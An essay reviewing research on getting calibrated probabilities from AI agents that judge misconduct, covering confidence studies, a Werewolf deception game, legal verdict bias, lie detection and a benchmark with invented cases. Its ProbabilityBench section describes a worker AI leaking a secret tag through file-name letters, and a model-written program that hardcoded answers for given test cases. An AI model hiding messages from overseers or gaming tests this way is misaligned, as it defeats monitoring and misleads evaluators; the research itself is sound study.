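Asking before the flag avoids the problem, provided the agent has already read the records. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) show why the reading matters. They trained models to state one confidence before reasoning about a question and another after answering it. The first can only estimate how often the model solves such questions, while the second can take account of the particular answer. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to give only the first had a calibration error of just 0.023 on mathematics problems,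 but its AUC was 0.508, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the wrong answers. When the model was trained to give both, the calibration error was 0.022 and the AUC of the second number was 0.797.

For the invoices, the number before reading would be the base rate for suppliers of this kind, and the number after reading would concern this supplier. The difference shows how much the records changed the agent's estimate. When Finlay and colleagues tested a smaller model on unfamiliar kinds of questions, the changes were small but in the right direction, with the second number on average 5.0 points higher than the first for right answers and 3.6 points lower for wrong ones.

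A company could also put the question to a fresh instance, meaning a new copy of the model that has not seen the first agent's conversation. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a fix, and separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance that it would succeed. The agents that reviewed finished fixes were still far too optimistic:

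| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A fresh instance has no earlier answer to defend, but it evidently keeps the model's other faults. Agents that saw only the task, before any fix existed, were about as overconfident as the reviewers. They ranked the tasks slightly better than the reviewers did in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For Claude, the AUC was 0.64 against the reviewers' 0.55. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. A plausible-looking accusation could also reassure a reviewer who is checking it.

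Asking partway through the work did not produce better estimates. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell by 46 points on tasks Claude solved and by 38 on tasks it failed, so the drop did not help identify failures.

Kaddour and colleagues also had models judge each other's fixes on 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's fixes higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own fixes 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's fixes 91% and its own 72%. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so the gaps may partly reflect quality, and GPT's higher ratings for its own fixes are not necessarily favoritism. Using a different model to check an accusation is still sensible because it may not repeat the first model's mistakes, but this experiment does not show that it would be better calibrated.

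### What happens inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, searched the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the source of inaccurate confidence statements. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict from these numbers how often a model would solve a given problem in 50 attempts. In one Qwen model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the success rate, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

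A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The Qwen model's activations therefore contained usable information about its chance of being right, but the number the model wrote depended on something nearly unrelated.

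Miao and Ungar also compared a prompt that asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem with one that asked it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. This time, they calculated the directions for confidence and accuracy by comparing high and low cases. The cosine between the two directions was +0.26 with the first prompt and −0.63 with the second. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the term is too strong because they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. The instruction to do both tasks seems to have been enough to cause the change.

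The researchers then corrected the stated numbers by adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations, choosing the multiple for each problem to match the first probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. A company that rents a model over the internet can't edit its activations, but it can ask for the probability in a request that contains no other task. It is unknown whether models have a comparable internal signal for somebody else's guilt.

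Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers another explanation for the mismatch. The number a model states mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while its token probabilities track correctness more closely. If this is right, just after an agent flags something is a bad time to ask it for a probability, because it has just committed itself.

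### Scales, wording and averages

Models use only a few of the numbers on a percentage scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on three sets of questions and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of all the numbers it stated. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those.

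Dai and Wang then varied the confidence scale. They scored each scale by how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model did the task itself, with 1 meaning that no information was lost. A scale from 0 to 20 worked best for every model, though GPT-5.2 scored only slightly higher than on 0 to 100 (0.95 against 0.92). Scales that started at 60 were clearly worse because the models kept writing numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's confidence ratings were well outside the range.

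The 0-to-20 scale is still a poor choice for fraud. Each step is worth five percentage points, so an agent can't report a 1% suspicion differently from a 2% one. Phrases are worse. Seven evenly spaced phrases are about 17 points apart, and ownership affected phrases more than any other format. A percentage with decimals lets the agent state a small probability, though these experiments didn't test whether models use decimals well.

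The stated number also depends on what the percentage refers to. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected confidence statements from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the statements were below 0.5, and the models stated high numbers even for wrong answers. An agent asked "How confident are you in your flag?" will probably do the same. The question "What is the probability that this claim is true?" is more likely to produce a low number when a low number is right.

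Even equivalent wordings produce different stated probabilities. Meyer and colleagues kept each model's trivia answers fixed and asked about them again, once with a paraphrased question and once for the probability that the answer was wrong. The stated probabilities moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and for 4% to 9% of answers they crossed an 80% threshold because of the wording alone.

Averaging several stated probabilities removes some of this noise. If an agent gives the same file the probabilities q₁ to qₙ, with mean q̄, and the outcome is y, then

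$$(\bar q-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-\bar q)^2$$

The squared error of an average of several stated probabilities equals their average squared error minus their variance. Suppose three runs put the probability of wrongdoing by an honest supplier at 20%, 40% and 60%. Their Brier scores average 0.187, but their mean of 40% scores 0.160. Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. When Meyer and colleagues averaged a model's stated confidence with the share of its repeated answers that agreed, they found no reliable gain for either model.

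### Asking for the innocent explanation

Kaddour and colleagues obtained better estimates by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before it stated a probability. Overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 points in the three models. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would discard the new data, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

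Part of the improvement came from lowering the estimates across the board. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 on fixes that failed, and the researchers got a much lower calibration error by mathematically adjusting its ordinary estimates. Claude's fell by 8 points on working fixes and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failing fixes suggest that these two models had insight into which fixes were bad, but neither difference was statistically significant.

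In an audit, the equivalent instruction is to look for faults in the accusation, such as innocent explanations of the payments. An instruction to look for faults in the supplier's records would probably raise the probability instead. Asking the agent to do both is safer than asking for either alone. The agent should also divide its probability among mutually exclusive explanations, so that the total is 100%. When the models in the ownership experiment rated the four options one at a time, their confidences added up to more than that. Depending on how the models were asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers looked like their own, and between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user.

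The source of an innocent explanation may also matter. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer from it and told it that another model disagreed, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as the other model's stated accuracy justified, whereas agreement moved it about as far as it should. An agent might likewise drop a justified suspicion too quickly after hearing an innocent explanation from the purchasing manager.

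### A prompt for the invoices

The following prompt applies these results to the supplier with eleven payments and no delivery notes. It should go to a fresh instance, before anyone has flagged the supplier.

1. "Here are the contracts, invoices and bank statements for one supplier." The message contains no earlier verdict, so the agent has no accusation of its own to defend and no one else's to agree with.

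2. "Consider this claim: between January and September, an employee caused the company to pay this supplier for work that the employee knew nobody had done, and the external auditor will confirm it by the end of next June." An auditor can settle a claim this precise, and the agent is less likely to rate its own review instead.

3. "Auditors confirmed such a claim for 8 of the last 400 suppliers without delivery notes." The 2% gives the agent its probability before reading. The figures here are invented. A company that has no such record should say so.

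4. "List the strongest evidence for the claim. Then list the most plausible innocent explanations, and say which records support or contradict each one." The agent has to examine the accusation as well as the supplier, and it does so before it commits to a number.

5. "Give a probability for each of these, adding up to 100%: the claim is true; the claim is false, but the payments involved an error or some other irregularity; the claim is false and the payments were in order." The total stops the agent from calling both fraud and an honest mistake likely.

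6. "Use numbers from 0.1 to 99.8, with decimals if needed." The range leaves room for small suspicions and rules out a 0% that would earn an infinite log score.

7. "Do not decide whether to report the supplier. Someone else will do that." This removes the second task and leaves the threshold to the company. It does not stop an agent from shading its number to influence that person, which is a separate problem.

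The company should run the prompt several times in separate instances and average the probabilities. It should keep the wording fixed, since a paraphrase alone could move some suppliers across the threshold. The prompt is untested, so the company would have to score its probabilities against the auditor's findings before relying on them.

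## AI judgments of lying and guilt: a game, court cases and lie detection

A few researchers have asked language models whether someone else was lying or guilty, rather than whether the models' own answers were right. Most collected only verdicts, but one group recorded the models' suspicions in a party game as numbers and scored them.

### Suspicion in a game of Werewolf

In Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them by talking. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 eight-player games. Each game has two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer who secretly learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. The Werewolves choose a victim every night, and the survivors debate and vote on whom to expel every day. The Villagers, Seer and Doctor win by getting rid of both Werewolves. The Werewolves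 win once they are as numerous as the other players.

After every statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, a distortion, a misdirection or a fabrication. Every other player privately rates the statement from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certainty of deception). Agarwal and colleagues grade these ratings against the speaker's own report.

Each player also keeps a running suspicion of every other player, which combines the newest rating s with the previous value D:

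$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,D_{\text{old}}$$

This is called exponential smoothing. If a player's suspicion of someone is 0.4 and the player rates the next statement 0.9, the suspicion rises to 0.75. If the player rates the statement after that 0.1, the suspicion falls to about 0.30. The suspicion mostly reflects the last statement or two, so one honest-sounding remark can remove most of a strong suspicion.

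The suspicions had Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the role, and AUCs of 0.55 to 0.58. Agarwal and colleagues call them "predictive but underconfident", meaning that the suspicions contain some signal but are too low. Speakers labeled 69.4% of statements deceptive, while the suspicion in the breakdown by role averages about 52%.

But the models' suspicions scored worse than two constant guesses that ignore the debate. Writing 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and writing 69.4% every time would have scored 0.694 × 0.306, or about 0.21.

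Low suspicion explains only part of this. If f is the share of deceptive statements and q̄ the average suspicion, the Brier score splits into

$$f(1-f) + (\bar q - f)^2 + \text{Var}(q) - 2\,\text{Cov}(q,y)$$

The first term is 0.212 and the second, the penalty for being too low on average, is about 0.030, for a total of 0.243. The remaining 0.02 to 0.05 comes from the last two terms, so the variation in suspicion added more error than it removed. Raising every suspicion by 17 points would lower the scores to between 0.23 and 0.26, still worse than always stating 69.4%.

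Agarwal and colleagues also report two results that look better than they are. The suspicions had an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.75. This measure averages the share of flags that are correct over different thresholds, and a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, here about 0.69. The players' accusations were correct 71% to 73% of the time, but a player who called every statement deceptive would have been right about as often.

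A deeper problem is that players labeled their own statements. Villagers have little reason to lie, yet they marked 71% of their statements as deceptive, compared with 76% for Werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers were admitting to hedging and cautious omissions. The Brier score therefore measures how well players guessed each other's self-descriptions, which is quite different from detecting a culprit.

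Players' roles would have been a more reliable standard for scoring, because the game's software records who the Werewolves are. Judged by role, the players' suspicions were little more accurate. Average suspicion was 53% for Werewolves and 48% for Villagers, but 55% for the Seer and 61% for the Doctor, who are both on the Villagers' side. Scoring by role also reverses the apparent bias. An average suspicion of 52% is too low as a probability that a statement is deceptive, but far too high as a probability that a Werewolf made it, since Werewolves made only 23% of the statements in this breakdown.

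Some of the published figures also disagree:

- The summary puts deception at 31% of Werewolves' turns, but the breakdown by role puts it at 76%. A table of deception types implies 40% for all players together, against the 69.4% reported elsewhere.
- The reported overall accuracy is 0.52, but the counts in the same table give 972 correct judgments out of 1,711, or about 0.57. Calling everything deceptive would have scored 0.72.
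- The text describes fabrications as easier to catch than omissions. In the table, players flagged 40% of fabrications, 58% of omissions and 51% of statements that the speakers considered honest.

The comparison with a constant holds despite these conflicts. The best constant scores f(1 − f), where f is the deception rate. This is 0.21 if f is 31% or 69.4%, 0.24 if f is 40%, and at most 0.25 for any f.

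Language models can do better at detection than they did in WOLF, even in a similar game. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) adapted the same software for ten players and removed the Seer. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in every role, the Villagers' side won all 11 games, compared with 10 of 100 in WOLF. Mittal then replaced one Villager with a Jester, who wins only by getting expelled and so tries to look guilty. The Villagers' share of wins fell to 35%, and the Jester won 58%. The models could find the most suspicious player, but they struggled when someone other than a Werewolf had a reason to look suspicious. An agent checking invoices might similarly suspect honest suppliers whose paperwork is chaotic.

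### Models that convict the acquitted

Researchers have long trained models to predict the outcome of criminal cases from written accounts of the facts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Beyond Guilt* that the Chinese datasets they reviewed contained only guilty verdicts, so models trained on them assigned a charge to every defendant. They created the missing acquittals by having a language model rewrite half of the cases. In an illegal logging case, for example, the crime required 10 cubic meters of timber, so the model changed the amount to 3. Other rewrites added self-defense or made the defendant too young to be responsible.

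Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, used real acquittals instead. They collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, of which 2,121 were acquittals and 1,291 convictions. Fraud and embezzlement make up more than a third of the charges. Their main measure is the false-guilty rate, the share of acquitted defendants whom a model finds guilty. They compared several systems built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model:

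| System | Acquitted defendants found guilty | Convicted defendants found guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Zhang and colleagues' rewritten cases | 82.9% | 49.9% |
| Structured prompt | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| Debate among copies of the model | 43.0% | 94.7% |
| Lawyer agent | 16.7% | 68.7% |

The structured prompt produced guilty verdicts for nearly everybody, and the rate barely differed between people whom the courts had convicted and those they had acquitted. The trained model convicted the people whom the courts acquitted more often than those whom the courts convicted. Jeong and Lee believe that it learned to look for artificial signs of innocence that appear in the rewritten cases but not in real ones. That would explain the false convictions, but not why the model acquitted half of the people whom the courts convicted.

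The lawyer agent is the same Qwen model with different instructions. The system decides the case in three stages, covering whether the act fits the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defense justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. At each stage, the model gives a provisional ruling as judge, writes the best defense it can as lawyer, and then rules again as judge, taking the defense into account. An acquittal at any stage ends the case.

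In one case, a 76-year-old man who had lost at cards came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant. The defendant pinned him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police came, and the man died. The model first judged this excessive because someone had already taken the knife away. In the role of lawyer, it pointed out that the attacker was still struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, who had called the police twice. In the role of judge, it then accepted the self-defense claim.

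The instruction to defend the accused mattered more than having a second opinion. On a smaller set of partly rewritten Chinese cases, the full system had a false-guilty rate of 23.2%, compared with 56.4% when an ordinary critic replaced the lawyer. A defense can also be too persuasive. Adding the lawyer to the model trained on rewritten cases made that model acquit 99.6% of the guilty.

It is less clear whether the lawyer improves the reading of evidence. On the Korean cases, the gap between the two conviction rates is 52 percentage points with either the lawyer or the debate. The lawyer system wrongly convicted about 557 fewer people than the debate did, and wrongly acquitted 335 more. The lawyer seems to have raised the threshold for conviction without separating the guilty from the innocent any better. Jeong and Lee similarly describe the lawyer in their Chinese cases as a counterweight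 that moves the decision boundary.

A court may want a higher bar. Jeong and Lee quote the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%. A court could not apply that threshold to these systems, because they return verdicts without probabilities. The verdicts also do not always match the written reasoning. The lawyer system wrongly acquitted 404 people, nearly all at the first stage. In about two thirds of those first-stage errors, the model's reasoning was that the act fitted the crime, but its final label was "no".

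The size and direction of the lean depend on the model and the prompt. The lawyer lowered the false-guilty rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Korean cases from 76.8% to 62.0%, barely changed that of GPT-4.1 mini (59.7% to 58.5%), and raised that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 36.7% to 46.4%. On a second set of Chinese cases, Qwen with a plain prompt leaned toward acquittal. It convicted 29.6% of both the innocent and the guilty, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. When Jeong and Lee had it first list who did what, to whom and with what intent, it convicted 56% of the innocent and 78% of the guilty.

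Part of the guilt bias may be a reasonable response to an unusual test. The models read the facts as the prosecution presented them, and in 69% of the acquittals the court found that the offense had not been established, often for lack of proof. The prosecution's account may not reveal that the proof was weak. Acquittals also make up 62% of the Korean test set, while the usual datasets consist almost entirely of convictions. By Elkan's rule for changing base rates, a case that deserves a 50% probability of guilt in this test would deserve 97% in a court that convicted 95% of defendants, if convictions and acquittals each looked the same in both places. A model that expects most defendants to be guilty could be well calibrated in such a court and do badly here. Verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish this expectation from excessive trust in prosecutors.

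Models may also judge some defendants more harshly than others. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had language models play jurors with various backgrounds and political views. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background was opposite to their own and more lenient toward those who shared it. An emotional statement could hurt a defendant, because jurors might take it as a sign of guilt. An AI agent could make the same inference about a supplier who answers its questions angrily.

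### The right direction but the wrong size

Whether someone was negligent depends partly on what a reasonable person would have done. Legal questions like this have no hidden fact to discover, so the natural comparison is with the judgments of ordinary people. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments on such judgments with up to eight language models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of the two experiments described here, every model answered in hundreds of separate sessions. In about half of those sessions, the model played a person of a given age, income and political leaning, and the model ratings below come from that half. The sessions shared no information, so a model could not adjust its answers in one to match its answers in another.

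In the negligence experiment, someone fails to take a precaution and an accident follows. Human participants judged this more harshly when 90% of people took the precaution than when 10% did, by 5.0 points on a 21-point scale. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worthwhile changed their judgments by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Legal textbooks put more weight on cost, but the models' judgments, like the participants', depended more on common practice. Both factors affected the models too strongly, however. Common practice changed the models' judgments by 9.7 points, about twice as much as it changed people's, and cost changed them by 4.4 points, about four times as much.

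In the consent experiment, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points. The clerk lies about the points in one version and about what the product is in the other. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but also that the customer had consented more fully in that version. The models reproduced this odd combination.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | People | Models |
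|---|---|---|
| Consent, lie about the product | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent, lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Importance, lie about the product | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Importance, lie about the points | 6.31 | 6.41 |

Here the models exaggerated the difference in importance, and their difference in consent was only a third as large as people's. No single correction would fix these numbers, because the models overreacted to some facts and underreacted to others. The model closest to people also changed from one experiment to the next. In the negligence experiment, the role-playing brought the models closer to people on cost but took them further away on common practice.

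These ratings are opinions about blame and consent, not probabilities that something happened, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. They still suggest that an agent reading invoices may use the right clues, such as a supplier doing what few others do, but give them twice the weight they deserve. This wouldn't matter to an investigator who used the agent only to rank suppliers on that clue, but one who acted on every supplier with a stated probability above 20% could investigate many people merely for being unusual.

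### How people respond to a confident accusation

A stated probability usually goes to a person, who may not simply accept it. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested this with lie detection. Their 373 participants each judged ten written accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Half of the accounts contained lies. Each account came with the verdict of a lie-detecting AI, shown as a position on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and participants gave their own judgment on an identical slider.

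The AI was fictitious. The researchers knew which accounts were true and made the AI right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others. They told participants its accuracy and assigned its confidence at random from five levels.

On a 0-to-100 scale, participants moved the AI's accusations an average of 19.4 points toward truth, but moved its exonerations only 5.3 points toward deception. They moved more confident accusations further. With the better AI, they moved very confident accusations 26 points and very confident exonerations 15 points. With the worse AI, they moved them 40 and 23 points.

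Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered 50% would be 45 points away from a typical "very confident" verdict and only 5 away from a hesitant one. It is more informative to see where participants ended up. Adding the average shifts to the middle of each confidence range gives these approximate probabilities that the account was a lie:

| AI's verdict | AI's probability of a lie | People's, with the 89% AI | People's, with the 54% AI |
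|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident accusation | 95% | 69% | 56% |
| Hesitant accusation | 55% | 47% | 49% |
| Hesitant exoneration | 45% | 37% | 39% |
| Very confident exoneration | 5% | 20% | 28% |

Confident accusations did make people more suspicious, so "reject" is too strong a word. People discounted them, and discounted them more than confident exonerations.

The word "incorrectly" is fair only for the better AI. The researchers assigned confidence at random, so that AI's accusations were right about 89% of the time however confident it looked, and the participants' estimate of 69% was too low. The worse AI's accusations were right about 54% of the time, so the participants' estimate of 56% was almost perfect and the AI's 95% was far too high. Their larger mistake with this AI was to trust its exonerations. After a very confident one, they put the probability of a lie at 28%, when it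 was about 46%.

With the better AI, the participants' caution made their judgments less accurate than the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.90. With the worse AI, the participants had an AUC of 0.57 and the AI alone had 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

The researchers offer two explanations. First, participants who thought they were better lie detectors than the AI departed from its judgments more, although people generally do little better than chance at this task. Second, people tend to assume honesty and to see a false accusation as socially damaging. Nothing was at stake in the experiment for the participants or the people they accused, and real consequences might make people more cautious about accusing others. Choosing to consult the AI may make them less cautious. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people who had asked for an algorithm's verdict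 followed its accusations more often than people who received one unasked.

An 89% accurate lie detector is also more accurate than the typical real one. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 models that classified statements as true or deceptive. The average accuracy was 74.4% when half of the statements were lies, and large language models did no better than simpler methods. When one class made up 90% of the statements, the models averaged 83.6%, so always naming the larger class would have been more accurate. The labels on the statements were often doubtful, as in WOLF. Only 36 of the 289 research reports in the review used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

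### One lean or several errors

Language models do not lean toward guilt in all of these tasks. WOLF's players suspected less deception than the speakers admitted to. Qwen convicted too many or too few defendants depending on the prompt. Arbel's models rated consent lower than people did when a clerk had lied, which is harsher on the clerk, but no fact establishes that the human ratings are right. The lie-detection experiment shows an aversion to accusations only in its human readers, because the AI's verdicts were invented.

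The errors also call for different remedies. If a model is too suspicious by a steady amount, it is enough to lower its probabilities or raise the threshold. In WOLF, suspicions corrected this way would still score worse than giving every statement the same probability, because they hardly distinguished deceptive statements from honest ones. The plain Qwen prompt had the same defect. Arbel's models responded to the right facts, but would need a separate correction for each kind of fact. In the courtroom test, a lawyer's argument changed the verdicts a great deal, but without probabilities it is hard to say how much of the change was better judgment.

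Who wrote the evidence may explain some of the difference between the tasks. Jeong and Lee's models read a prosecutor's account and mostly agreed with it, while WOLF's players heard from the suspects themselves. A company's agent could face either situation, since one file may begin with a colleague's complaint and another with the supplier's own explanation. The company could test for this by writing up the same resolved cases twice with the same facts, once from the accuser's side and once from the accused's. If the agent gives 60% to one version and 20% to the other, the choice of teller has influenced at least one of those numbers.

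## An audit in which the true probability of misconduct is known: ProbabilityBench

If an agent estimates a 60% probability that a supplier committed fraud and an investigation then finds fraud, that finding doesn't show whether the evidence justified 60%, 20% or 90%. Even a large set of resolved cases shows only whether the agent's probabilities are right on average.

A researcher can check a single probability only in an invented case, where she knows how often the evidence accompanies wrongdoing. Dai and colleagues invented such cases for ProbabilityBench (October 2026), a test with three artificial worlds. In one, a model judges whether an AI worker leaked a secret.

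### Census questions without a certain answer

A 2024 census test by Cruz and colleagues was a partial precedent for ProbabilityBench. In it, 17 models predicted facts that a short description of a person doesn't determine, such as income.

In one version, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions and read off the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A and B. Base models gave probabilities too close to 50%, while instruction-tuned models pushed them toward 0% or 100% regardless of how uncertain the income was. When the researchers instead asked the tuned models to write the probability as a number, calibration improved substantially, with a small but consistent loss of discrimination.

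This is useful evidence in favor of asking an agent for a probability, because much of the uncertainty was in the cases themselves, as it is in suspected fraud. But even a survey of 3.2 million people includes few who match a detailed description exactly, so it can't show whether the probability given for any one person was right.

### A secret letter in a file name

In ProbabilityBench's covert-transfer world, a worker AI files reports with a reviewer. The worker has access to a confidential project tag, a single letter, which must not reach the other agents on the system. Only the reviewer can open a report, but every agent can see its file name, which contains a 16-letter identifier that the worker generates. The worker could leak the tag by writing it into the identifier.

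In half of the cases, chosen at random, all 16 letters are random. In the other half, the worker replaces one of them with the tag: the fifth letter in a progress update, the ninth in an experiment result, or the thirteenth in an error report. The model under test reads a memo that gives the report type, the identifier and a range of letters that includes the tag. The memo does not mention the rule about positions.

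For example, a worker might file an experiment result under the identifier qmzt-ravb-gkpw-ucen, with a memo that places the tag somewhere from e to h. The ninth letter is g, which is in the range. If the worker leaked the tag, the ninth letter is the tag, which is equally likely to be any of the four letters, so the chance of seeing a g is 1/4. If the worker did not, the chance is 1/26. For a range of m letters, Bayes' rule combines these chances with the prior probability of 1/2:

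$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{letter in range})=\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac1m}{\frac12\cdot\frac1m+\frac12\cdot\frac1{26}}=\frac{26}{26+m}$$

The probability of a leak is 0.867 with a range of four letters, 0.765 with eight, and 0.963 if the memo gives the exact tag. It never reaches 1, because an honest worker's random letter will sometimes match the tag by accident. If the ninth letter is outside the range, the probability is 0, since a leak would have put a letter from the range there. The other 15 letters are equally likely with or without a leak, so they don't affect the probability.

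Dai and colleagues used the four-letter ranges for their main comparison. Because 26 is not divisible by four, the last range contains only y and z, and the probability of a leak given a match there is 0.929. An auditor who knew the rule and flagged every match would catch every leak but also accuse about one honest worker in seven. She could not avoid these false accusations by studying the memo, because a coincidence and a leak can produce identical memos.

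The memos come from a fixed template that always expresses the same fact in the same phrase. The researchers prove that this makes the text exactly as informative about the outcome as the underlying facts, so the calculated probability is correct for a model that reads only the memo.

### Measuring the distance from the true probability

Since the researchers know the true probability, p\*, they can grade a stated probability, q, without using an outcome at all. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

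$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)=p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{q}+(1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}$$

If p\* is 0 or 1, the term with a zero coefficient counts as zero. The result is how much stating q instead of p\* worsens the expected log score. It is 0 if q equals p\* and positive otherwise. Unlike the log score, it leaves out the uncertainty that a perfect reader would have, so a single reply is enough to measure the error.

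For a memo with a true probability of 86.7%, some possible answers score as follows.

| Stated probability of a leak | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.59 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 86.7% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.23 |
| 99.9% | 0.53 |

Treating the match as near-certain proof scores worse than giving a probability of 50%, and clearing the worker completely scores far worse than either. To avoid infinite scores, the researchers raise probabilities below 0.1% to 0.1% and lower those above 99.9% to 99.9%.

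An agent that wrote 50% on every memo would average 0.47 at the four-letter setting. An agent that had found the rule, but wrote 99.9% for every match and 0.1% for everything else, would average 0.29. Its probabilities would still be poor, even though its verdicts would be as accurate as possible.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 50 labeled memos that included the exact tag and had it write a program to judge new ones. One of the resulting programs had this fault. It applied the correct rule and reached the best possible expected accuracy, 98.1%, but it returned a probability of 1 for every match, where the right answer was 0.963. The researchers had asked for the best classification accuracy, which the program achieved. But someone who read its output as a probability would have been certain that every matching worker was guilty, when one in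 27 was innocent.

Because the researchers knew the true probabilities, they could also detect cheating. In a separate condition, they gave the model the answers to the test cases and told it to maximize its accuracy on them. One program contained the correct rule plus a list of eleven honest workers' identifiers that matched the tag by accident. It got every test case right, so an evaluator with only the outcomes would have ranked it first. Measured against the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.2%, below the 98.2% that the rule alone would have achieved.

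### Models that return probabilities instead of text

The main comparison covered 16 models. Eight were ordinary text-generating models and eight were decision models, a kind of product that appeared in September 2026 when the company TypeSafe AI released Jev. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes how it works. A program sends Jev a text or a record with one or more questions. Jev returns a number for its confidence that a statement is true if the question is yes-or-no, a probability for each option if it is a choice question, and a position on a scale if it is a score question. TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output.

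TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* promotes Jev as a source of "structured answers your code can use directly". The company credits the quality of the probabilities to a training method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Special training may not be necessary. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) describes open systems that get the same kind of answers from existing language models, some without additional training. It found that existing models' own output probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's.

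In ProbabilityBench, each model saw 25 labeled examples before every new memo. The examples showed whether the worker had leaked the tag, but not the true probability. The other two worlds concern whether reviewers will accept a scientific paper and whether a company will default on its debts. Each model assessed 300 new cases in each world for each of three random samples, a total of 900 cases per world. The researchers told the text-generating models to give the probability of the event, "not confidence in your chosen answer", even when the opposite was more likely.

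Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest (best) average KL divergence in the covert-transfer and credit worlds, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest in peer review. Both are text-generating models. Dai and colleagues show the other covert-transfer scores only in a chart.

Decision models did better once the researchers considered price. For each of the three worlds, the researchers listed the models that no other model beat on both cost and accuracy of probabilities. Decision models took ten of the 14 places on these lists. Perplexity Decider, from the search company Perplexity, was the cheapest model in all three worlds, at 2 cents per million input tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. This difference would matter much more to a company that screens millions of payments than to one that reviews a few suspicious suppliers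 a month.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has no result for covert transfer because a content filter blocked 16 of its 900 replies. The model returned a valid answer to every case about papers and debts. The filter may have reacted to the subject of secret messages. If so, it could also interrupt an agent auditing real misconduct. A company should decide in advance what happens to a file when the agent returns nothing.

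### When more examples made the probabilities worse

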